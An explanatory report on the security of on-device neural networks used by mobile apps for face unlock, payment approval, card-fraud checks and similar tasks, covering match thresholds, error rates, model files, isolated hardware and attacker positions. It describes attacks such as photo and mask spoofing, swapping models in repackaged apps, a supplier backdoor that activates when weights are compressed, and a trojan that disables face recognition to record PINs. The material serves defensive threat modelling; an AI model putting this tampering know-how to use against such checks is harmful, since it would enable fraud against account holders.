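# Security of on-device AI models that mobile apps use for face unlock, payments and other safety-critical functions

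## How a phone turns a camera image into a security decision

An on-device model is a trained neural network that a phone stores and runs itself, instead of sending data to a server. A neural network is essentially a long chain of arithmetic. Engineers train it by feeding it many examples and adjusting the constants in that arithmetic until its outputs are right often enough. Phone makers and app developers use these networks to sort photographs, transcribe speech and blur the background of video calls, but also for security. A network may estimate whether a face belongs to the phone's owner, whether the image shows a live person or a printed photo, or whether a bank card is genuine. The result then determines whether the phone unlocks or a payment goes ahead.

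The network outputs only a number or a list of numbers. Other software has to turn this output into a yes or a no, and much of the security of a face check depends on that software.

*SoK* (short for "systematization of knowledge"), a survey by Huang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), divides an on-device AI system into four layers. The input layer takes data from the camera and converts it to the format the model accepts. The model layer is the file that contains the trained network. The runtime layer is the software that loads this file and runs the network on the phone's processors. The hardware layer underneath determines what other software on the phone can read or change while the network runs.

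### From the camera to a list of numbers

In an app with its own face check, the camera delivers a frame of several million pixels, most of which don't show the face. A small detection network finds the face. Code then crops the frame, rotates it so that the eyes are level, shrinks it to the size the recognition model accepts (112 by 112 pixels is common) and rescales the colour values to the range used in training. The recognition model receives only the result of these steps. If the crop is off or the colours are scaled wrongly, the model returns a worse answer without an error message.

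The runtime passes the small image through the model, which produces a face embedding, a list of commonly 128 or 512 numbers that represents the face. The model has been trained so that the lists for two pictures of the same person are much closer together than the lists for pictures of different people. Nobody chose what each number means, and no single number corresponds to a feature such as the width of the nose. The app computed and stored one of these lists when the owner enrolled, and it now compares the new list with the stored one.

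Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the (In)Security of Cross-side Face Verification Systems in Mobile Apps*, call this one-to-one matching, because the software tests one claimed identity against one reference rather than searching a database for the most likely name. In the apps they studied, liveness detection comes first, checking that a live person, not a picture or recording, is in front of the camera. This check usually uses its own models, which track face movements or measure how the skin reflects different colours of light.

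Face ID, the iPhone's built-in face unlock, follows the same steps with better hardware. According to Apple's *Biometric security*, the phone first checks that the user's eyes are open and directed at the device. It then projects thousands of infrared dots and reads them to produce a depth map of the face, along with a flat infrared image. The camera system captures a series of both in random order, digitally signs them and sends them to the Secure Enclave, an isolated part of the chip. A neural network there converts them into what Apple calls a mathematical representation, which the Secure Enclave compares with the enrolled one. A separate network checks for photos and masks, according to Apple's *Facial matching security*, and the phone discards the images after computing the representation.

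### Similarity and the threshold

A common measure of closeness between two embeddings is cosine similarity. Multiply the two lists position by position, add up the products, and divide by the lengths of both lists, where the length is the square root of the sum of the squares:

similarity(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

The result is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction, 0 when they are at right angles, and negative when the angle between them is greater than 90 degrees.

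Suppose an embedding had only three numbers and the app stored (2, 1, 2) when the owner enrolled. The owner now looks into the camera in daylight and the model returns (4, 4, 7). Multiplying the matching numbers gives 8, 4 and 14, which add up to 26. The lengths of the two embeddings are 3 and 9, so the similarity is 26/(3 × 9), or about 0.96. The table adds three more invented visitors and shows what happens to each at three settings of the threshold, the score above which the software accepts a match.

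| In front of the camera | Embedding | Similarity to (2, 1, 2) | Threshold 0.90 | Threshold 0.80 | Threshold 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owner in daylight | (4, 4, 7) | 0.96 | accept | accept | accept |
| Owner's sister | (2, 2, 1) | 0.89 | reject | accept | accept |
| Owner in dim light | (2, 6, 3) | 0.76 | reject | reject | accept |
| Stranger | (−1, 2, 2) | 0.44 | reject | reject | reject |

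At a threshold of 0.90, the app locks the owner out in dim light, which is a false rejection. At 0.70, it lets the owner's sister in, which is a false acceptance. At 0.80, it makes both errors. No threshold gets all four cases right, because the sister scores higher than the badly lit owner. Only a better model or a better picture could separate them, which is one reason Apple lights the face with its own infrared source.

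Choosing the threshold therefore means trading false acceptances against false rejections. Android's requirements are much stricter about false acceptances. The Android Open Source Project's *Measure biometric unlock security*, part of the public documentation for Google's phone operating system, sets a false acceptance rate of 1 in 50,000 for built-in biometric unlocking and a false rejection rate of 10%. This is reasonable because a rejected owner can type a PIN. A developer who ships a face model has to make the same choice, and repeat it whenever the model changes, because a score of 0.80 from one network does not mean the same thing as 0.80 from another.

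The stored reference can also change. According to Apple, when Face ID narrowly fails to recognise a face and the user enters the passcode straight afterwards, the phone captures the face again and adds the result to the enrolled data. This helps Face ID recognise users whose appearance changes, for example with a beard or make-up, but a lookalike who knows the passcode may be able to shift the reference towards their own face.

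Once the score has cleared the threshold, the software acts. In an app with its own face check, the action may hang on a single comparison in the app's code: if the score exceeds 0.80, open the account screen. Built-in face unlock can tie the result to something sturdier. On Android a successful check produces a signed token, and the component that manages cryptographic keys verifies the token before it allows the use of a key, according to the Android Open Source Project. (A developer can also have a server compare the faces, in which case the phone only captures the image.)

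### Random strangers and deliberate imitations

The false acceptance rate (FAR) is the share of attempts by people other than the owner that the software accepts, when those people aren't trying to imitate the owner. Apple's *Optic ID, Face ID, Touch ID, passcodes, and passwords* puts the chance that a random person could unlock a phone at less than 1 in 1 million for Face ID and less than 1 in 50,000 for Touch ID, the fingerprint reader.

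These are chances for one try, and phones allow several. If one try fails with probability 1 − FAR, then n independent tries all fail with probability (1 − FAR)^n, and the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − FAR)^n

For a rate of 1 in 50,000 and five tries, the formula gives 1 − 0.99998^5 = 0.000099996, or almost exactly 1 in 10,000. This matches the probability of up to 1 in 10,000 that Apple states for a user who enrols five fingerprints, which gives a stranger's finger five chances to match.

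Five tries by the same stranger are not independent, because a face that looks nothing like the owner's on the first try will look nothing like it on the second. This helps the defender. At a single-try rate of 1 in 50,000, a randomly chosen stranger's chance of getting in within five tries is at most 1 in 10,000. Without a limit on tries, the risk would be much higher. If 50,000 different strangers each tried once, the chance that at least one got in would be about 63%. Apple requires the passcode after five failures, and a developer who ships a face check has to set a limit too.

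Any such rate is an average over the population, and Apple warns that false matches are more likely for twins, siblings who look like the user, and children under 13. The rate is also hard to measure. A developer who compares the faces of fifty colleagues with one another has 1,225 pairs. If none of them match, the developer can rule out only rates worse than about 1 in 400 (at 95% confidence, treating the pairs as independent), so the test cannot confirm a rate as low as 1 in 50,000.

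Engineers measure false acceptance and false rejection rates on random inputs, so neither rate accounts for an active attacker (Android Developers Blog, 2018). Google's Android team therefore added the spoof acceptance rate, which is the share of attempts with an imitation of the owner, such as a photo or mask, that the software accepts.

Testers measure it with a different experiment. Under the protocol of the Android Open Source Project, at least ten people enrol their faces. For each kind of fake, the tester first looks for the phone's weakest spot by moving the fake around the camera in steps of ten degrees, and then makes at least ten attempts per person from the position that worked best. The rate is the number of unlocks divided by the number of attempts:

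SAR = (S₁ + S₂ + ... + S_E) / (U × E) × 100%

Here E is the number of enrolled people, U is the number of attempts made against each person, and Sᵢ is the number of attempts against person i that unlocked the phone. Seven unlocks in 100 attempts give a rate of 7%. An attempt counts only if the phone responds with an unlock or a message, so the total excludes attempts in which the camera never got a usable picture.

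A low false acceptance rate does not imply a low spoof acceptance rate. The false acceptance rate depends on how well the model tells two people apart, but a photo of the owner shows the right face, and a good recognition model will give it an embedding close to the stored one. Under Android's protocol, a fake is valid for the test only if it would pass the match with anti-spoofing switched off. A phone whose recognition model never confuses two people could therefore still unlock for every printed photo of its owner, with a false acceptance rate of zero and a spoof acceptance rate of 100%. Raising the threshold, the standard way to reduce false acceptances, does little against a photo that scores about as high as its subject, so liveness detection has to reject it.

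Android's three security classes for biometrics all have the same false acceptance rate for random strangers, 1 in 50,000, but their official limits for fakes are much looser. The spoof acceptance rate may reach 7% in the strongest class, 20% in the middle one and 30% in the weakest. Even in the strongest class, the permitted rate for fakes is 3,500 times the rate for strangers. If attempts were independent, at least one of five would succeed about 30% of the time at a 7% rate. *Biometrics pros school Google on Android PAD specs*, an October 2023 article in the trade publication Biometric Update, reported criticism that a class described as strong should permit something closer to 1%, which would give five attempts about a 5% chance. The critics have a point, though 7% is the certification limit and individual phones may do much better. Anyone judging a face check needs both rates, and has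 reason to be suspicious of a vendor that offers only the lower one.

### What a model file is, and who has it

The recognition model is a file, often a few megabytes in size. It contains a graph of operations, which specifies the arithmetic steps and their order (multiply these values by those, add, replace negative results with zero, pass the outcome on), and the weights, which are the constants that training produced. Huang and colleagues also list the required shape of the input and output among the file's contents, along with extras such as category names for a classifier (a model that chooses between categories). Changing the weights changes what the graph computes without changing the app's own code, so someone who reviews only that code learns very little about whom the model accepts.

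Apps store these models in standard formats. LiteRT (formerly TensorFlow Lite), Google's software for running models on phones, uses .tflite files. Google's *LiteRT overview* says developers can download a ready-made model in this format or convert one from PyTorch, TensorFlow or JAX, the usual training toolkits. Developers often also compress the model, for example by storing each weight with fewer digits, so that it fits in the phone's memory and runs fast enough.

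Google says that a model running on the device needs no round trip to a server, works without an internet connection, and doesn't require personal data to leave the device. These advantages matter a lot for face checks. A user who unlocks a phone dozens of times a day will not wait for a server each time, the phone has to open in a tunnel, and many people would rather not upload their faces.

Running the model on the phone means that the developer has to hand it over. Outsiders can only send inputs to a model on a server and read its answers, but a model inside an app goes to everyone who installs the app, including people who want to take it apart. Huang and colleagues describe this as moving the model outside the boundary that the developer controls. Whoever holds the phone can look for the model file, the threshold and the cropping code in the app, study them, or try to change them. Having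 the model file makes it considerably easier to fool the check on somebody else's phone, though it isn't enough by itself.

### Isolated hardware and signed apps

One of the two general protections phones have for this process is the trusted execution environment (TEE), a part of the processor isolated from the main operating system. The Android Open Source Project's *Trusty TEE* describes one example, a small operating system called Trusty that runs on the same processor as Android but is separated from it by hardware and software, so that a malicious app or a flaw in Android does not expose what runs inside. Apple's counterpart, the Secure Enclave, has its own processor and encrypts its memory. According to Apple's *The Secure Enclave*, it should protect sensitive data even when an attacker has taken over the kernel, the core of the main operating system. Built-in face unlock relies heavily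 on this kind of isolation. The Android Open Source Project's *Face authentication HIDL*, a guide for phone makers, requires a TEE for face recognition in the strong class, along with secure camera hardware to prevent anyone from feeding in false images. Huang and colleagues find that phones still lack a widely adopted way for developers to run their own models inside a TEE, so a face check built into an app normally runs in ordinary memory. Isolation also does not make a model more accurate, so one that mistakes a mask for a face will make the same mistake inside a TEE.

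The other protection is the app signature. Before release, a developer computes a hash (a short fingerprint) of the app package and signs it with a private key. According to the Android Open Source Project, an Android phone verifies the signature at installation, and under the current signature schemes any change to the package, including a change to a model file inside it, makes the signature invalid. But Android accepts self-signed certificates and does not check the signer's identity with a central authority. Someone can unpack an app, swap the model, rebuild the app and sign it with a new key, and the phone will treat it as a properly signed app by a different developer. The signature does prevent a quiet swap on a victim's phone, because a replacement app must be signed with the original key to access the old app's data, according to the Android Open Source Project's *Sign builds for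 release*. It does not stop people from running an altered copy on their own phones, and a server cannot distinguish that copy from the original unless the developer has added another check.

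## Listing the security tasks that on-device models perform

The harm a mistaken or altered model can do depends on how the app uses its output. A model that mislabels holiday photos is a nuisance, but one that accepts any face in a banking app could let a thief empty an account. A security review therefore begins by listing the models an app uses and recording each model's input and output, what the app does with the output, and whether anything else checks it.

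### Finding the models

On Android, model files are typically in the app's assets folder or raw resources, according to *Stealthy Backdoor Attack to Real-world Models in Android Apps* (2025). One app may contain several models that work together. Many apps may also contain the same model, because developers often start from a public pre-trained model instead of training their own. The source of each model matters because a flaw in a popular public model may affect every app built on it.

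A security reviewer should search an app for both model files and names in its code, because an app can reach a model through a software library or a server as well as through a file. *LLMAID* (Liu, Zhuo and colleagues, 2025) extracted the names of code packages, functions, model files and web addresses from Android apps and asked a large language model what each one does. This method found AI parts in 1,366 of 3,819 apps, while an older tool that looks for fixed keywords found 603. But it missed two apps whose only trace of AI was a .tflite file, which a security reviewer would want to find. It also has less information to work with when developers scramble the names in their code.

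The next step is to use the app, since some models load only on demand. *VisionAId* (2026) describes an Android assistant for people with visual impairment that loads each model when the user first opens the function that needs it, and releases it half a second after the screen closes. A tester who looked only at the start screen would miss most of the models. The assistant's speech recognition can also switch to a cloud service if the phone lacks a local version, so the inventory has to record where each task runs and whether that can change.

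The hardest question to settle is what else checks the model's answer. Running the same model on a second camera frame is a weak check, because a photo that fools it once will probably fool it again. A check is stronger if an attacker has to do something different to get past it, such as learn a PIN or steal a cryptographic key.

The table shows typical arrangements. A particular app may well lack the check in the last column.

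| Task | What goes in | What comes out | What the software does with it | What else checks it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phone unlock | Face image, sometimes with depth | Match score; live or fake | Unlocks the phone | Limit on tries, then the passcode |
| App login with built-in face unlock | The same | A plain yes, or permission to use a key | Opens the account | A server, if it verifies a signature made with the key |
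| Payment approval with built-in face unlock | The same | The same | Releases the payment | The bank; a PIN for larger amounts |
| Liveness detection at account opening or password change | Short video of the face | Live or fake; a picture to compare | Continues or stops the process | Face comparison on a server; identity document |
| Card or document scanning | Camera frames | Number, name, expiry date | Fills in a form | Checksum, the user, the card issuer |
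| Card-fraud check | Frames of the card | Number, logos, signs of a screen or paper | Allows or blocks a suspicious payment | Rules on a server |
| Malware detection | Features of an app's code or behaviour | Harmful or harmless | Warns or blocks | The app store's own scan |
| Scam detection | Call audio or messages | Likely scam or not | Warns the user | The user |
| Sensitive-image filter | A picture | Score for each category | Blurs or blocks it | The user or a parent |
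| Age estimation | A selfie | Estimated age | Grants or refuses access | Identity document, in borderline cases |
| Medical screening | Photo of the skin | Likelihood of melanoma | Advises a visit to a doctor, or doesn't | A doctor, if the user goes |
| Traffic-sign reading | View of the road | Type of sign | Shows or announces it | The driver |
| Banknote recognition | Picture of a note | Denomination | Speaks the value aloud | Often nothing |

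### Unlocking, logging in and paying

Phone unlock, login and payment approval may all use the same built-in face unlock, though their stakes are very different. Phone unlock falls back to the passcode after a few failed attempts, so someone who has watched the owner type it can get in without the owner's face.

For a face login, the reviewer needs to know what the app receives after a successful check. If it receives only a success result, nothing outside the app verifies that result. If the check instead lets the phone sign a message with a key held in isolated hardware, a server can verify the signature.

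Payment regulators have begun to include biometric checks in their rules. The Reserve Bank of India (2025) required at least two authentication factors for almost all domestic digital payments by 1 April 2026. Acceptable factors include biometrics, either "device native" or based on Aadhaar, the national identity system, so the rules permit face checks but do not require them.

Two conditions in the Indian rules affect the design of such a check. First, except when the customer uses a physical card at the point of sale, the proof of at least one factor must be unique to the transaction. A face match alone does not meet this condition because the owner shows the same face every time, but a fresh signature on each payment could. Second, if one factor is compromised, the other must remain reliable. This is hard to achieve on a phone that both checks the face and stores the key, and it depends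 heavily on the isolated hardware. If a payment breaks the rules and the customer loses money, the bank or other issuer must repay the whole loss.

The National Payments Corporation of India (NPCI) runs UPI, the country's system for instant payments by phone. In October 2025, it began letting customers approve UPI payments with their phone's fingerprint reader or face unlock. The method is optional, according to an NPCI circular that Upstox quotes. Financial Express' *UPI gets biometric authentication* (2025) gives an initial limit of 5,000 rupees (under $60). NPCI's own payment app still requires a PIN above that amount, according to EdexLive's *BHIM adds biometric login for UPI payments up to Rs 5,000* (March 2026). The issuing bank also verifies each transaction cryptographically, according to Biometric Update's *India introduces face authentication for payments in UPI*.

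Customers made over 611 million UPI payments by fingerprint or face in June 2026, worth 254 billion rupees, according to The Tribune's *Biometric authentication set to play bigger role in UPI payments* (2026). The average payment was about 416 rupees, far below the limit. The total doesn't separate the two methods, so it doesn't show how many payments depended on a face check. *India pushes device biometrics across UPI and card payments* (Burt, 2026) reported in September 2026 that India was extending device biometrics to card payments, where biometrics and passkeys (cryptographic keys that a user unlocks on the phone) replace one-time passwords.

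Vietnam went further than permission. From July 2024 its central bank required a biometric check for online transfers above 10 million dong, about $400.

The 5,000-rupee limit caps the loss from a single wrong acceptance only when the check approves a payment. Indian customers can also set or reset their UPI PIN with an Aadhaar face check, which runs through a separate app called FaceRD. Since the PIN protects larger payments, a wrong acceptance here could cost much more than 5,000 rupees. An inventory of security tasks therefore needs an entry for setting and resetting PINs, separate from payments.

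When an app lets customers change a payment password with a face check, the password usually can't back up that check because the customer has forgotten it. Opening an account is harder to secure because there is no enrolled face to compare with. The app typically asks for an identity document and a short video, runs liveness detection on the phone, and sends a picture to a server, which compares it with the photo on the document. This gives a second check on the person's identity, but if the server accepts the phone's liveness result without examining the video, only the phone has checked that the person was present.

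### Reading bank cards and catching fake ones

Card scanning began as a convenience. A model reads the card number, the app fills in the form, and the customer can correct mistakes. The app can also check the reading with the Luhn algorithm, a checksum built into card numbers. Starting from the right, it doubles every second digit, subtracts 9 from any result above 9, and adds up all the digits. The total for a valid number is a multiple of 10. For the short number 2634, the total is 4 + 6 + 6 + 4 = 20. If the model misreads the 3 as an 8, the total becomes 4 + 7 + 6 + 4 = 21, and the app can discard the reading. The checksum catches any single misread digit, but it doesn't stop a thief, because a stolen card number passes the check.

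The same kind of model becomes a security check when an app asks customers to scan a card to prove that they have it. People who buy stolen card numbers online usually don't have the physical cards. If they use a stolen number in an app and the card's owner disputes the charge, the app's operator has to refund the money and pay a fee. *Doing good by fighting fraud* (Abi Din, Venugopalan and colleagues, 2021) measures one such check, Boxer, and presents a successor called Daredevil.

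Boxer scans the side of the card that shows the number. One part reads the number, another detects signs that the camera is pointing at a screen, and a third finds prominent objects such as the bank's logo. The first six digits identify the kind of card, so a number from a Chase Visa card next to a Bank of America logo suggests a fake.

Daredevil scans both sides of a card. A small classifier sorts each camera frame into "number side", "other side" or "no centred card" while another model reads the number. Both models keep running for a second and a half after the first successful reading, so that the software can correct misreadings by vote. The software then passes up to six frames with a centred card to two more models, one that detects screens, paper and other fake media and one that detects tampering. It also combines each model's results by vote, so if the first model detects a screen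 in three frames out of five, the verdict is a screen.

The phone sends a summary of the models' results to a server, which applies fixed rules and makes the final decision. Keeping the card images on the phone protects customers' privacy, but the server receives only what the phone reports. Abi Din and colleagues acknowledge that someone who alters the app, the video or the models can fool the system. They use Apple's and Google's services to check the app's integrity, and describe the result as an arms race. The server's rules are therefore a weaker second check than their place in the table suggests.

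### The customers whose phones were too slow

Boxer also failed to read the cards of many honest customers. Abi Din and colleagues collected results from 496 apps between July 2019 and November 2020, covering about 3.5 million phones. Running the same models, iPhones processed an average of 10 frames a second and read the card for 88.6% of users, while Android phones averaged 1.3 frames a second and read it for 46.7%.

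Each frame is another chance at a clear picture. Android users who failed gave up after about 16 seconds, by which time their phones had processed roughly 16 frames. iPhone users who failed waited about 21 seconds, long enough for some 190 frames. If each frame had an independent 5% chance of a good reading, 16 frames would produce at least one 56% of the time, and 190 frames almost always. (Real frames are not independent, since bad lighting spoils them all.)

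Nearly 45% of the Android phones ran at less than one frame per second, and on those, fewer than a third of users got their card read. A company might not notice the problem, because these phones made up only 4.2% of all the phones in the study. But they are mostly cheap phones, and in a fraud check, a user who can't scan their card can't clear themselves of suspicion. The study counted failed scans, not customers whom an app turned away, and some users may have given up for reasons unrelated to the phone.

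Daredevil replaced Boxer's two reading models with a single one that has 44% fewer parameters. It also processes several frames in parallel, and its makers trained it on 2.5 million real and synthetic card images. These are the Android results:

| Frames per second | Boxer: share of phones | Boxer: success | Daredevil: share of phones | Daredevil: success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 | 44.6% | 31.9% | 4.9% | 37.9% |
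| 1 to 2 | 29.7% | 50.0% | 10.1% | 84.1% |
| 2 or more | 25.7% | 68.7% | 85.0% | 91.9% |
| All | 100% | 46.7% | 100% | 88.5% |

This is a large improvement, but the two systems ran in different sets of apps on different phones. Xiaomi phones made up 24% of Boxer's Android sample and about 1% of Daredevil's, so some of the gain may come from better phones. Owners of the slowest phones still failed more than half the time.

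A large international app tested Daredevil's fraud check for three months. The app flagged 12,474 payments as suspicious and asked for a scan. Daredevil approved 7,612 and blocked 4,862. Only 12 of the approved payments led to a complaint from the card's owner and a forced refund. Abi Din and colleagues call this a false negative rate of 0.16%, but it is the share of approved payments that turned out to be fraudulent. The app didn't release the data needed to calculate what fraction of thieves got through or how many of the blocked customers were honest. In a separate test, four of the researchers made 310 scans of 105 real cards, and Daredevil wrongly flagged seven of the scans. Bouncer Technologies, which employed several of the researchers, funded the work.

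If a developer plans to use a model to control access, the inventory needs an entry for what happens when the model returns no result. A second route, such as a call from the bank or a manual review, would give the owner of a slow phone another way to get access.

### Warnings, filters and estimates of age

Malware and scam detectors more often give advice than make a final decision. A malware classifier uses an app's features to label it harmful or harmless. *Taming the Security-Energy Paradox* (2026) converts several such classifiers to LiteRT's format and times them, but on a simulated Pixel 6 running on a computer, so the results are weak evidence of speed or battery use on a real phone. Scam detectors look for suspicious patterns in calls or messages and warn the user, who decides whether to act on the warning. If the user takes the absence of a warning as a sign of safety, a missed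 scam may do more damage than it would have done with no detector.

A sensitive-image filter scores a picture for content such as nudity and blurs it if the score exceeds a threshold. On Android, Google's SafetyCore component provides this classification to apps. An adult can usually tap to see the picture anyway, so a false alarm does little harm. The filter matters more on a child's phone, where a parent's settings may be the only other check.

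Age-estimation models guess a person's age from a selfie, and the service uses the estimate to decide whether to let them in. No model can reliably tell a 17-year-old from an 18-year-old by face, so a careful service sets its threshold several years above the legal limit and asks anyone who falls below it for a document. A lower threshold would let many teenagers through, and without the document check, adults who look young would be shut out. The model estimates only the age of the face it is shown, so a child can get in by having an older sibling take the selfie, unless another check ties the face to the account.

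### Health, roads and banknotes

Some on-device models don't protect accounts, but their errors can still hurt people. Huang and colleagues describe an app that estimates whether a photo of the skin shows melanoma and refers the user to a dermatologist. The dermatologist will correct a false alarm, but a user who is wrongly reassured may never see the doctor who would have caught the mistake. The inventory therefore needs a separate entry for each type of error.

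Language models are harder to inventory because they produce text instead of a score. *Toward Zero-Egress Psychiatric AI* (2026) describes language models that run on phones to support decisions about mental health, including one with 3.8 billion parameters that takes up about 2 gigabytes after compression. Keeping everything on the phone protects private conversations, but it also prevents a server from catching a dangerous answer. Any check has to run on the phone or come from a clinician.

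A blind person who uses a phone to identify a banknote may have no way to check the result. VisionAId's assistant recognises Romanian banknotes entirely offline. If such a model mistook a 100-lei note for a 10-lei note, its user could lose 90 lei and never find out. Drivers who use an app to read traffic signs can usually see the sign too, though perhaps not if they depend on the app. Developers can reduce the risk of banknote errors by requiring the same result from several frames and having the app tell the user when a result is uncertain.

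### How common these models are

Only a small share of apps contain an on-device model, but many people use those apps. In October 2025, AppBrain's *Machine learning SDKs* found TensorFlow Lite (now LiteRT) in 0.95% of apps on Google Play, and these apps accounted for 11.19% of installs. The 0.95% figure is probably a little low, because AppBrain covers all popular apps but may miss libraries in obscure ones. According to *THEMIS* (2025), TensorFlow Lite powers nearly half of the apps that use deep learning, so the share of apps with any on-device model may be about twice the share with TensorFlow Lite.

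Liu and colleagues found a much higher share, 36%, because they chose apps whose store descriptions advertised AI. Their sample covers apps published from 2019 to 2023 and includes cloud services, so it is a poor guide to app stores as a whole. It is more useful for showing the mix of tasks, with text recognition making up 18% of the computer-vision components and face recognition 17%.

Older surveys found similar results. *An Empirical Study of AI Techniques in Mobile Applications*, by Li, Dang and colleagues, identified 56,682 AI apps among 7.26 million apps (0.8%), again including those that use the cloud. Previous studies, such as the 2021 survey of model protection by Sun and others, covered one or two thousand AI apps.

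None of these surveys counts the apps in which a model makes a security decision. They also miss apps that rely on the phone's built-in face unlock, because that model is part of the phone and is not stored in the app. Some apps do use their own models for security. DeepPayload, a 2021 study of tampering, lists apps for face authentication, parental control and cash recognition among those affected.

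## Working out who could make the model wrong, and what would follow

An inventory of models shows where an app depends on a neural network. To decide which models need the most protection, a developer also has to work out what damage a wrong answer from each one could do, and who could cause that wrong answer.

### From a wrong answer to a loss

The same procedure works for every model in the inventory:

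1. Write down the wrong output exactly. "The model accepts a printed photo of the owner" is specific enough to follow, and "the face check fails" is not.
2. Find the next thing the app does with that output, such as opening an account or speaking a banknote's value.
3. List the checks still in the way (a PIN, a review on the server, a transaction limit), and cross out any that the same attacker can already get past.
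4. Estimate the largest loss before one of the remaining checks stops it.
5. Ask who could undo the loss, and how long that would take.

It is easy to count too many checks. A PIN stops a stranger who found the phone on a bus, but it does nothing against malware that recorded the owner typing it. Written as a formula,

expected loss = attempts × P(model is wrong) × P(other checks fail, given that the model is wrong) × loss that nobody recovers

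Suppose one attacker in five gets past the face check and one in 100 gets past the PIN. Multiplying these rates gives one in 500 for getting past both, which is right only if success at one check is unrelated to success at the other. If the people who know the PIN are the owner's family, who also have plenty of good photos, the true figure may be close to one in 100.

A check that the attacker hasn't compromised can stop a loss even after a payment has been authorised. Biometric Update's *Deepfake CEOs, stolen lawyer identities fuel alleged $129M fraud* reports that, according to US prosecutors, impostors persuaded an employee of a New York investment bank to authorise a transfer of about $2.85 million. The bank's back office stopped it before the money left. The impostors deceived a person rather than a face-recognition model, but a separate review can also stop a payment after a wrong match.

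When someone fools a company's face check, another company may also bear the loss. OECD's *Brazilian Police Dismantle AI-Driven Deepfake Fraud Ring* (2026), an entry in a public incident database with AI-generated summaries, describes criminals who used faked faces to pass telecom companies' checks. They took over victims' phone lines, then used them to get into the victims' financial accounts. A telecom company that counted only its own losses would greatly underestimate the harm a fooled check can do.

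Some of the damage is hard or impossible to undo. Victims often don't get stolen money back. *Mencegah Penipuan Digital*, an article in the Indonesian newspaper Jawa Pos, cites a survey by the mobile industry body GSMA in six Southeast Asian countries, in which 82% of victims of all kinds of scams did not recover their money. A lender can cancel a fraudulent loan once it accepts that the victim never applied. But a car crash can't be undone. A victim also can't reset a stolen face the way they can reset a password, as police in the Indian city of Hyderabad warn in a report by LatestLY.

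### A payment case with invented sums

Imagine a bank whose app approves payments of up to $300 with a face check and asks for a PIN above that. A customer has $6,000 in her account. A thief steals her phone, gets past the lock screen, and fools the app's face check with a photo. She needs two days to get the account blocked. How much the thief can take by then depends on the bank's rules:

| The bank's rules | Most the thief can take in two days |
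|---|---|
| No daily limit on payments approved by face | $6,000, in 20 payments |
| Daily limit of $900 on payments approved by face | $1,800, in 6 payments |
| The same limit, but a face check can also reset the PIN | $6,000, using the new PIN |
| The same limit, and a new PIN starts working after three days | $1,800, in 6 payments |

If thieves try this on 40 such customers' phones a month and the photo works on one phone in five, eight attempts succeed. The bank's customers lose $14,400 a month under the better rules and $48,000 under the worse ones. With the instant PIN reset, they would still lose $24,000 a month if the model made half as many mistakes, so delaying the reset would prevent more losses than buying the better model.

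The procedure needs to be repeated for wrong refusals. Suppose this bank's customers make a million face checks a month, and the app turns away the rightful owner in 1% of them, even after retries, so 10,000 payments are refused. If nine in ten of those customers type their PIN instead, 1,000 payments are still blocked, including some rent payments. The bank's fraud figures won't include these failures. A wrong refusal is worse for someone opening an account, who may have no PIN to fall back on.

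Developers should look closely at vendors' claims about how rarely their systems refuse genuine users. The Jawa Pos article reports that a laboratory test of the identity company VIDA's liveness detection found no wrong refusals in 50 genuine attempts by ten people. With so few attempts, the true rate of wrong refusals could be nearly 6%.

An attacker can also benefit when the face check refuses a user. GoldPickaxe is a banking trojan, a malicious app that poses as a harmless one to steal from the user's bank account. *GoldFactory / GoldPickaxe* (2026), an advisory from the Bangladeshi government's computer incident team, BGD e-GOV CIRT, describes a command that disables facial recognition on the victim's phone. The phone then asks for the PIN or pattern, and the malware records it. A review of the face check therefore has to include whatever method the app uses when the check is unavailable.

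### Four positions an attacker can hold

A thief holding the owner's phone has the enrolled face, the logged-in apps and usually the SIM card, but only a few tries and little time before the owner notices. A partner or flatmate may have several hours. The easiest way in is through the camera. Speight's *Why using face unlock on a phone could be risking your data* reports that testers at the British consumer organisation Which? fooled 133 of 208 phones with a printed photo. Most UK banking apps and Google Wallet detect weak face unlock and require a fingerprint or PIN, Speight adds, so the thief usually can't go straight to the money. But he can still read text messages and send emails from the owner's account, which is a common way to reset passwords for other services.

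A fraudster can use his own phone to claim somebody else's account without touching the victim's. He looks for an app that accepts a new user with the right personal details and face, so the functions at risk are account opening, PIN resets and transfers of an account to a new phone. He can alter the app or the phone's software without time pressure and try again if he fails. The victim still has her phone and suspects nothing. Frank on Fraud's *He Used AI Agents To Wear Other People's Faces And Steal Money* describes a case in which many victims first heard of the accounts in their names when the police rang. At the invented bank, the $900 limit worked because the customer reacted within two days. If she noticed nothing for a week, the fraudster could take the whole $6,000.

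A malicious or repackaged app on the victim's phone can record the PIN, read codes from text messages and collect videos of the face. It can also wait until the owner has passed the face check and then move the money, in which case the model has made no mistake. A repackaged app may also contain an altered model. Li, Hua and colleagues (2021) add in *DeepPayload* that an attacker may not need to repackage the app if it keeps its model in shared storage, where another app can replace it, or downloads it over a connection the attacker can intercept.

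The supplier of a model or software kit can tamper with it without access to anyone's phone, because developers put the supplier's files into their own apps and sign them. The signature protects everything in the app, including a bad model. Huang and colleagues describe a backdoor that stays dormant in the original model and becomes active when the developer compresses the weights to 8-bit integers, a routine step before release. A developer who tested only the file as delivered would not find the backdoor.

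A supplier threatens every task for which an app uses its model, so the table covers only the other three positions.

| Task | Thief holding the owner's phone | Fraudster on his own phone | Malicious or repackaged app on the victim's phone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phone unlock | Shows a photo or mask | Out of reach | Forces the owner back to the PIN and records it |
| Face login and payment approval | Shows a photo or mask | Moves the account to his phone, if the app allows it | Acts after the owner passes the check |
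| Account opening and PIN reset | Resets the PIN | Main target | Collects face videos and documents |
| Card scanning and card-fraud checks | Little to gain | Shows an imitation of the card | Copies the card's details |
| Age estimates and image filters | Little to gain | May be the child the check is meant for | Could replace the model |
| Malware and scam detection | Little to gain | Words a call or message to avoid a warning | Disguises its own code |
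| Skin checks, road signs and banknotes | Little to gain | Out of reach | Could replace the model |

### When the attacker controls the camera

Huang and colleagues consider attacks on a stored on-device model more practical than attacks that require control over its input. They call such control a strong assumption because users normally control their own inputs.

A patient who photographs her own skin at home wants a correct answer, and a stranger would have trouble getting anything into the picture. The same is mostly true for a driver, although he controls the camera but not the road. Somebody could put a sticker on a sign, but it would affect only passing drivers who used a vulnerable app, and whoever put it there would have little to gain.

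The argument fails for face verification because it depends on the user being the victim. The model has to determine whether the person at the camera owns the account, and if that person is a fraudster, he controls the input completely. When Huang and colleagues discuss reading a model from memory, they allow for attackers who run an app on their own modified phones, and the same allowance has to apply to the camera.

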